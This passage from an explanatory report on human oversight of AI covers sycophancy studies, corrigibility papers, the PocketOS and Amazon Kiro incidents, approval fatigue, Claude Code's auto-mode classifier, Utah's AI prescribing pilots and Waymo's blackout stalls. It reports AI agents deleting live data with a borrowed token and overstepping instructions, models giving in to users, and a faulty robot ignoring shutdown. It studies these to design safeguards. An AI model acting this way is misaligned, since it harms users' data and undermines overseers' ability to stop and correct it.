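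Forcing clinicians to follow every piece of advice would have caused other errors. The panel rated 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Asking clinicians for a short reason whenever they dismiss a red alert would let them keep the final decision and give the clinic some evidence about which alerts to change.

### What a scientist and a team of agents caught

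Penda's tool monitors the person, who decides what to do with its advice. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a scientist and several agents worked side by side and could all correct one another. They worked in three sessions at a synchrotron, a machine that produces very bright X-rays. The scientist guided the agents, which were built on Anthropic's Claude Code, for more than 50 hours while they mapped how tiny rods pack together in a film. A lead agent divided the work among others that ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next.

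The team kept every message and used them to trace who had introduced, noticed and fixed each corrected error. Depending on the session, 59% to 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. The agents count as participants too, and 40% to 55% of corrections involved more than one agent, so a correction with several participants didn't necessarily include the scientist.

The scientist's errors were mostly slips, misread statuses or inaccurate estimates. For example, the scientist gave the wrong data folder and entered a value that was off by a factor of ten. They once said that no data had been collected, and the lead agent corrected them using the files on disk. They also supplied the instrument's nominal distance from sample to detector, which the analysis agent used calibration data to show was inaccurate. In several of these cases, the agents could correct the scientist because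 they had evidence that came from elsewhere.

The scientist tended to notice when results made no physical sense. They saw on a plot that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of structure, and that the software had fitted orientations where there were no valid peaks. The scientist once asked for a minimum step of 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent found and fixed the fault in the code. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, where a setting can look right but have no effect.

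The study covers one scientist, three sessions and one agent platform, so the division of labour may owe a lot to this person's habits. It can also count only errors that somebody caught. A Claude model did most of the labelling, but the main result doesn't seem to depend on that model. When Luthra and colleagues counted only the corrections that two OpenAI models both confirmed, 58% to 70% involved several participants.

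### Agreeing with a mistaken user

An AI cannot check someone's false beliefs if it adopts them. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with a mistaken user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes *regressive* sycophancy, in which the model abandons a correct answer under pressure, from *progressive* sycophancy, in which it abandons a wrong one. Only regressive sycophancy is directly harmful, but a model that gives in to any objection will show both kinds.

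*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study of ten models and seven tasks in which just asking "are you sure?" changed the model's answer 46% of the time. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested the effect of adding a wrong suggestion to each problem. Average performance fell by 7%, 11% or 34%, depending on how the suggestion was presented. Some of the strongest models became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with a misleading justification written by a model. Reasoning step by step gave no clear protection.

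The rates also vary between models. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared answers before and after the user stated a false belief. DeepSeek without reasoning switched from a correct to an incorrect answer most often (12.1%), while Doubao with reasoning gave about as many correct answers overall as before.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (October 2026) investigated why models drop an answer when the user objects. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages of training. The behavior was largely absent from the base models, which have only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. When the user named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely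 held ones. If that is typical, users can infer very little about whether a model was wrong from the fact that it backed down.

An objection is evidence that an answer may be wrong, so the remedy can't be a model that never changes its answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users object to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. In 1,000 answers, users will object to 80 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so about 53% of the answers they object to are right. If the model is right 97% of the time and users behave the same way, about 80% of the answers they object to are right. In both cases, the model should look for further evidence rather than switch just because someone objected. Users can help by asking an open question before they say what they believe.

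In other settings, models favour their own work too much. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own output and could be more biased.

The same model might therefore give in when a user objects to a correct sentence, but prefer its own draft to the user's better one when asked to compare them. This makes it a poor judge of whether a person was wrong to override it. If an editor has rewritten a model's draft, the organisation should check both versions against the facts, or have someone compare them without knowing who wrote which.

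### Two systems that override pilots

Aircraft designers have had to decide when a machine may take control from a pilot without permission. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with Auto GCAS, an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by the last moment when the aircraft can still clear the ground, the system levels the wings and puts the aircraft into a climb. Its designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. In 2016, the system saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a hard turn.

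Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight, when the pilots were right to want the nose up. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

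| | Auto GCAS | MCAS, as first designed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The aircraft's position and motion, and a terrain map | One of the aircraft's two angle sensors |
| When it acts | At the last moment, when a pilot would normally have acted already | As soon as the reading is too high |
| How long it acts | One recovery, then the pilot has control again | Repeatedly, while the reading stays high |
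| How the pilot stops it | A switch on the stick | Two switches that cut power to the tail's trim motor; pulling back on the controls doesn't stop it |
| What pilots knew | They trained with it | Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual |
| Effect of a false alarm | Usually an unwanted climb | A push towards the ground |

The difference in evidence was probably the most important, since comparing the two sensors would have exposed the false readings. But any sensor arrangement can fail, and a failure in Auto GCAS would usually do less damage because the system acts briefly and steers the aircraft away from the ground. The two designs also rest on different assumptions about the pilot. Hardly any pilot wants to hit a mountain, so the designers of Auto GCAS could safely assume that one who is about to is unconscious or has lost track of where they are. But a pilot who keeps pulling the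 nose up may well have a good reason.

Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew met the same fault, cut the power and landed safely. They first had to work out what was wrong while several warnings were going off, which the next day's crew did not manage to do. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they had reached. When power to the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back.

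### Should a machine obey?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that we lose something valuable if machines always do what people want, a rule that MCAS might suggest. They write that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Both want the same thing, but only the person knows what that is. The robot learns about it from the orders, which are usually but not always the best ones. Milli and colleagues define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as

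$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})]$$

where *R* is how good the action is for the person. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero, since the two actions are the same. A robot with a correct model of the person, which chooses the best action given all the orders so far, never has a negative advantage on average. The advantage is zero throughout only if the person always gives the best order. For anyone who makes errors, a robot that sometimes disobeys will do better. The more errors they make, the more it can eventually gain, though it also learns more slowly because their orders are less informative.

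The proof depends on the agent having a correct model of what the person cares about. The clinic's agent, for example, might have learned that the receptionist cares about urgency and waiting times, but be unable to represent whether a patient can climb stairs. When the receptionist moves someone to a later slot in a ground-floor room, the agent will treat this as an error and move them back. It disobeys in exactly the cases where the person is acting on information the agent lacks. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. It is therefore safer to give a machine too many features than too few.

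They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken by itself, makes sense under some set of preferences it can represent. If too many don't, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

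*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) showed that a robot that is unsure what a fairly rational person wants has a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that this fails if the robot's idea of what people could want is wrong, so a faulty robot may not obey an order to shut down.

In one example, one machine in ten has a sign error, so it counts a large loss as a large gain. The error matters for half of the people the machine might serve, so in 5% of cases it takes an action that loses the person 50 points. This lowers the average score by 2.5. Even if every other case scored the maximum of 2 points, the average would be −0.6. Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that it will gain by continuing and ignores the order. If the designers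 build the machine so that it cannot ignore the order, the person's average score can reach 0.9. Even this fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the order works.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Milli and colleagues also recommend that robots err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable. Carey's argument is stronger for orders to stop than for orders to act, because people most need to stop a machine when everything else about it has gone wrong. If an agent wrongly refuses to cancel 24 appointments, the receptionist can still cancel them by hand, but if it wrongly refuses to stop cancelling them, it does more damage every minute it runs.

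## Permissions and approvals that limit damage

An order to stop helps only if someone gives it in time, and an agent can do serious damage in seconds. Designers therefore also set limits before the work starts. Permissions restrict what the agent can do, even if nobody notices an error. Approval points make the agent wait for a person's consent, which gives that person a chance to catch an error before the agent proceeds.

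### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

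The agent ran into a mismatch in its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It used an access token, which works like a password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't realise that it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. The backups were apparently lost too, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

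The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

PocketOS got all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery, and Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that it was complete. The deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps additional "disaster backups" at another site. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than Crane feared, though the rental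 firms still went a weekend without their records.

The two accounts disagree about whether Railway offers tokens with limited access. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including some that cover only one project or environment, and says this token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Narrower tokens may do little to protect customers in a hurry if they are hard to find.

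Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped, a 48-hour delay before it erased a volume that someone had deleted through its website. The delay didn't apply when a program requested the deletion, and Railway erased those volumes at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced a week later that the delay now covers both.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in the system

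When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule from its instructions never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them (git is a program that tracks versions of code). It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the rule didn't prevent the deletion. Read literally, the rule didn't cover it, because the agent sent a request to a hosting company and ran no git command. The model would have had to work out that the same reasoning applied.

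Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". The model reads a prompt along with the rest of its input. The prompt makes some actions more or less likely, but the model can misread it or give it too little weight. A prompt can also be lost during a long session, as Summer Yue's order to wait apparently was.

An enforced rule is a check in a separate program that handles the agent's request. If a token doesn't permit deletion, the server rejects a request to delete a volume, regardless of the agent's reasoning. The check works equally well whether the request came from a slip, a mistake, or malicious instructions that the agent followed on a web page.

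Enforcement only works if somebody sets the rule correctly. Railway's server did check PocketOS's token, and the token passed. Enforced rules are also crude. A booking system can easily prevent the clinic's agent from deleting records, but it can't easily tell which patients can wait six weeks. The agent needs instructions for that kind of judgement, so it is sensible to use enforced rules to block whatever must never happen and the prompt to guide the rest.

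### Setting the limits

The basic principle, which computer security adopted decades ago, is *least privilege*: a program gets only the access its task requires. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, extends it to agents that pass work to other agents. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, proposes that authority should shrink at each step. If $A_1$ is the set of things the first person may do, $A_2$ the set they grant to an agent, and so on down the chain, the last agent may do only

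$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

and only with permissions that have not expired. Suppose the receptionist may read referral letters, change bookings, text patients and edit their records. The agent gets the first three permissions, and a helper agent that sends the texts gets only the third. If the helper misreads a message and tries to cancel an appointment, the system refuses. The design also ties permissions cryptographically to the chain, so a token that an agent happened to find in a file should not work for it. If any check fails to run, the action doesn't go ahead.

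Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential files and send email could send the files to a stranger. Tallam proposes tracking what an agent reads and, once it has read confidential files, blocking outside messages for the rest of the session. The central decision program worked as intended in tests, but Tallam has not yet tested the whole design with live agents.

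Other limits cap how far an error can spread. Each leaves a gap.

| Limit | For the clinic's agent | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permission | It can move appointments but not edit records | A move to the wrong date |
| Expiring permission | Its access to the booking system ends at 5 p.m. | Anything it does before 5 p.m. |
| Separate test and live systems | It practises on copied bookings, with a different password | Errors that arise only with live data |
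| Rate or spending limit | It makes at most 30 changes an hour and spends at most £10 a day on texts | A single very harmful change |
| Preview | The receptionist sees all the changes before any takes effect | Errors the receptionist doesn't recognise |
| Staged release | It handles one doctor's patients for a month before any others | Rare errors, and those peculiar to other doctors |

If the agent is limited to 30 changes an hour and someone checks the bookings every two hours, it can make at most 60 wrong changes before anyone has a chance to see them. Cutting the limit to 10 an hour reduces this to 20, but the agent then needs more than two hours to clear a day with 24 patients. A rate limit would not have helped PocketOS, because a single request did all the damage. Its separate staging environment did not help either, because the token also worked on the live system.

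### Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down after an engineer let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

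Wang and colleagues describe the agent as inheriting the engineer's elevated access and bypassing the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems. "Bypassing" may wrongly suggest that the agent got around a check. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineer in this case didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required.

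Amazon disputes the newspaper's version and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption was brief, without giving its length, and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It also says that no customers contacted it about the event, and that the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

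Amazon also called the involvement of AI "a coincidence", The Decoder reports, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The engineer's role did allow the deletion either way, but an AI agent may have been more likely to make it. Organisations often give experienced staff more access than they need and trust them not to use all of it, and an agent that inherits that access may use it less cautiously. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems, which makes sense whether or not AI made the deletion more likely.

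### Where approvals fail

At PocketOS and at Amazon, nobody had to approve the step that did the damage. Requiring approval only at the start of a task doesn't solve this, because the agent may choose the dangerous step much later. Neither does a confirmation the agent can give itself. If Railway's server had asked the sender to type "DELETE", the agent could have typed it. Crane wants the confirmation to go through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as a text message to the owner.

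An approval request can also show too little information. The command that deleted PocketOS's data consisted of the word "volumeDelete" and an identifier made of letters and numbers. Anyone asked to approve it would have had to look up the identifier. A useful request might read: "Delete the live database? It holds all current reservations, and the last separate backup is three months old." The system should fill in those facts instead of the agent, because the agent had mistaken the live data for test data.

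Too many requests can also cause *approval fatigue*, where people consent without looking after a long run of harmless requests. The best published figures come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly appropriate, and people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Still, people can judge what the agent intends from a plan, which they often can't do from a single command.

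Many users have turned off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Other users have given standing permission to programs such as Python, which can run almost any command, so they rarely see a request.

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may do better with their own files, since the testers were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. But the decline within a session suggests fatigue as well as indifference.

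### Fewer requests

If an agent makes 100 approval requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, a person spends 50 minutes a day reviewing them. If only five of the requests could do real harm, reviewing just those takes two and a half minutes. The person could spend five minutes on each of the five and still save half the time.

Reducing the number of approval requests won't make reviewers reliable on its own. Someone who sees only five a day is less likely to tire, but Anthropic's testers let about five out of six dangerous commands through even early in a session. Reviewers need to spend the time saved examining each remaining request properly, with the relevant facts in front of them.

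The system also has to identify which actions need a person's approval. An ordinary program can catch many of them by type: deleting data, spending money, changing permissions, contacting people outside the organisation, or altering a live system. But type is a crude guide, because some actions of these types are harmless, such as deleting a scratch file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that judges each command that simpler rules don't settle. This model is given what the user wrote and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

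This check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the study (89.0%). The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through. If their misses had been independent of the model's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring their approval for every command in addition to the check would therefore have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product. The check also does worse on some real cases. In an earlier test on 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions in real use, the check missed 17%. In most of these misses, it correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. In one case, it counted a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history. The check rarely raises false alarms, however, and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

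Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own study shows that people review poorly when they click through requests, so these reviews need a separate step with time set aside.

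### Loosening the checks with experience

An organisation can start with strict approval checks and relax them as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults who answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages.

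| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| One, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Two, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

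Nolla can move up a stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with the physicians and no serious adverse events, and gets the state's written approval. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. Anything else goes to the company's clinicians, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and patients check in every week. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants relief from certain rules and explicitly does not endorse the product. Patients who are physically harmed can still take legal action under any law the agreement doesn't waive.

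The stages are good at exposing common errors. If the AI wrote a dangerous prescription for one patient in 20, the chance that none would turn up among the first 100 is about 0.6%. They are much worse at exposing rare ones. If a serious harm has probability *p* for each patient, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the "rule of three": after *n* patients without harm, we can be 95% confident only that

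$$p < \frac{3}{n} \text{ (approximately)}$$

If an AI is used with 100 patients and seriously harms none of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of serious harm is about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit is about 0.6%. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of seriously harming none of the first 100 and a 61% chance of seriously harming none of the first 500. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 patients with no serious harm.

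Under the 95% agreement target, a disagreement over the strength of a cream counts the same as one over a dangerous prescription, so an AI that made five serious errors in 100 could meet the target. With only 100 patients, the true agreement rate could also be about 89% even if the observed rate is 95%. Automation bias may raise agreement too, because the physicians review prescriptions that the AI has already written.

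Suppose that in stage three the AI treats 1,000 patients a month and gives one of them a dangerous prescription. A 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including that patient each month, so reviewers would take ten months on average to find such a case, and the pilot lasts only twelve. Reviewing every side effect should find some of these cases sooner, provided patients notice and report them. Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is enough to expose fairly rare prescribing errors if the cases resembled the new patients, but a test on records cannot expose side effects.

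The restriction to skin treatments probably protects patients from rare errors better than the thresholds do, because it limits how much harm a wrong prescription can cause before a physician sees it. An earlier Utah pilot has less of this protection. In that pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

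Utah's medical board objected that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician approves every renewal in phase one. This answers the objection only during phase one. The two reviewed groups total 1,250 patients, more than twice as many as Nolla's, but they average fewer than seven patients for each of the 192 drugs. An error that affects only one of those drugs could easily first occur after physicians have stopped checking every case.

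## Stopping the AI and taking over

Permissions and approval points let some errors through. Someone then has to stop the AI while it is working, and often finish the task themselves. A *handover* is the transfer of control between the AI and a person during a task. Handovers take time, and many errors leave little time to act.

### The time budget

A handover has five steps. The system signals a problem, the person notices the signal, the AI brings the task to a state it can safely hold, the person finds out what is going on, and the person acts. If each step waits for the one before, the handover works only when the time available, *T*, is longer than all five together:

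$$T > t_{\text{signal}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{safe}} + t_{\text{explain}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

Suppose a car is steering itself at 130 km/h when its cameras show that the lane markings end 300 metres ahead. It will get there in 8.3 seconds. Raising the alarm takes 1 second, and the driver then needs 2 seconds to notice it, 4 to work out what is wrong and 3 to get the car under steady control. That adds up to 10 seconds, so the handover fails. If the car brakes gently to 80 km/h as it raises the alarm, it takes 11.3 seconds to reach the same spot, and the driver has control with 1.3 seconds to spare.

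Lengthening *T* is often easier than making people faster. If the clinic's agent held its texts for ten minutes before sending them, the receptionist would have that long to spot a wrong date. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds and nobody got a signal, so a stop button would not have helped.

Stopping an AI partway through a step can do more harm than letting it finish. A car that stops halfway across a tram line is in more danger than one that keeps going and clears it. If someone stops the clinic's agent after it cancels a patient's old slot but before it books the new one, the patient has no appointment. Designers therefore need to mark the points where stopping is safe and let the AI continue to the next one, as long as it is close. This makes sense only when the half-finished step does more harm than the finished one, so an agent that is deleting the wrong emails should stop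 immediately.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured handovers most thoroughly in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, doing something that occupied their eyes, or taking over for the first time in the experiment. They also took longer when a visual alert came without sound or vibration, and when the situation was less urgent.

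Many of the short takeover times come from staged emergencies in which drivers had only a few seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead let 26 drivers in a simulator take over when they felt ready. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, or between 3 and 29 if they had been reading. Ten seconds would be enough for most of these drivers but not for the slowest, whom designers have to plan for.

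Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily drive well. In *Take over! How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided faster but drove worse. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert to the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals, so it is weak evidence of whether the driver understands what is happening. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

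Most participants in these experiments are in a simulator and know that the researchers will ask something of them. As Bainbridge's argument implies, a driver whose car has driven itself without a problem for months has less reason to be ready and less recent practice. Wang and colleagues include the case of a Tesla driver who died when his car drove under a lorry crossing the highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, although the car gave seven visual and six audible warnings.

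### When the driver doesn't respond

Some handovers will therefore fail however good the alert is, so the system needs a *fallback*, a reduced way of working that doesn't depend on anyone answering. UN Regulation 157 sets one out for cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. When the car approaches a situation it can't handle, it must keep driving while it issues a *transition demand*, which tells the driver to take over. The demand must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning the manoeuvre, unless the car or the driving system has a severe fault.

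The regulation sets a target of braking at no more than 4 m/s². At 60 km/h, the top speed in the original version, a car that holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate stops about 200 metres after the demand. Since January 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h, and at that speed the car needs about 520 metres. The system has to detect a problem at least that far ahead, or slow down earlier.

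A car stopped in a motorway lane with its lights flashing is safer than one that keeps driving when it can't see, but it is still an obstacle. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has pushed for a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition" in SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of driving automation. A level 3 car can rely on a person to take over, while a level 4 car has to reach a safe condition by itself. Smith says a car that stops in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3 even if nobody is in the driver's seat.

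Newer UN rules would cover automated driving more generally, including cars with no driver. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote in June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a structured safety case and to monitor their cars once they are on the road. UN regulations take effect at least about six months after adoption, so these rules could start around January 2027 at the earliest.

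### The San Francisco power cut

Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have no driver to take over, so they request advice from remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. The company had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

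The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco, they had few problems at first. As the outage continued into the evening, requests outgrew the staff's capacity to answer them, and cars waited where they were. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing, counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. However, in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) reports nearly 1,600 *stoppages* of at least two minutes in the company's data. One car can stall several times, so the number of cars may have been lower.

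A queue like this can quickly become unmanageable. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose all 70 are working and each takes a minute to answer a request. At 60 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 80 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes almost nine minutes to reach the front. These rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate because Waymo declined to say at the hearing what its ratio of operators to cars was or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

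Stalled cars can also create more requests. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the jams, and suggests that staff may need to free particular cars first. He adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

The cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from the cars had slowed the hotline too. A second way to reach help is of little use if it gets overloaded at the same time as the first. Crews had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Waymo's staff or tow trucks moved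 most of them, but first responders moved two.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the queue, though the design of the cars contributed. The confirmation check was an approval point, and the cars stood in traffic while they waited for an answer. Waymo eventually used a better fallback, telling the fleet to pull over and park, then bringing the cars back to its depots in waves. If every car had pulled over and parked by itself after a minute without an answer, the queue would have done much less damage.

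Even that order has to reach the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections, but an earthquake could easily cause both a backlog and lost connections, so a car needs to be able to park without contacting anyone.

Waymo has since changed the system so that it can notify the whole fleet of an outage, and cars at dark signals no longer need to request confirmation. This removes most of the demand that caused the backlog, but it also removes the human check from those crossings. That is reasonable if the cars rarely needed the check. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest they rarely did, although a person confirmed some of them first.

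Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists training standards for remote staff, a 30-second limit for answering first responders, and a manual override that lets responders move a car themselves. Officials can also close an area electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules don't ensure that a car can leave in time, since other stalled cars may box it in.

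A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, reviewed Waymo's written plans. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked the company in May for its procedures in major disruptions and approved its expansion in August. San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys, but the staff ruled that road safety was the DMV's responsibility. The staff judged whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements, so their approval doesn't show that the procedures would work in another blackout.

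### Closed lanes on the freeway

In San Francisco, the cars sent too many requests for help, but on freeways they drove into closed lanes without treating the closures as a reason to stop. A fallback that starts only when the AI detects a problem doesn't help in that case.

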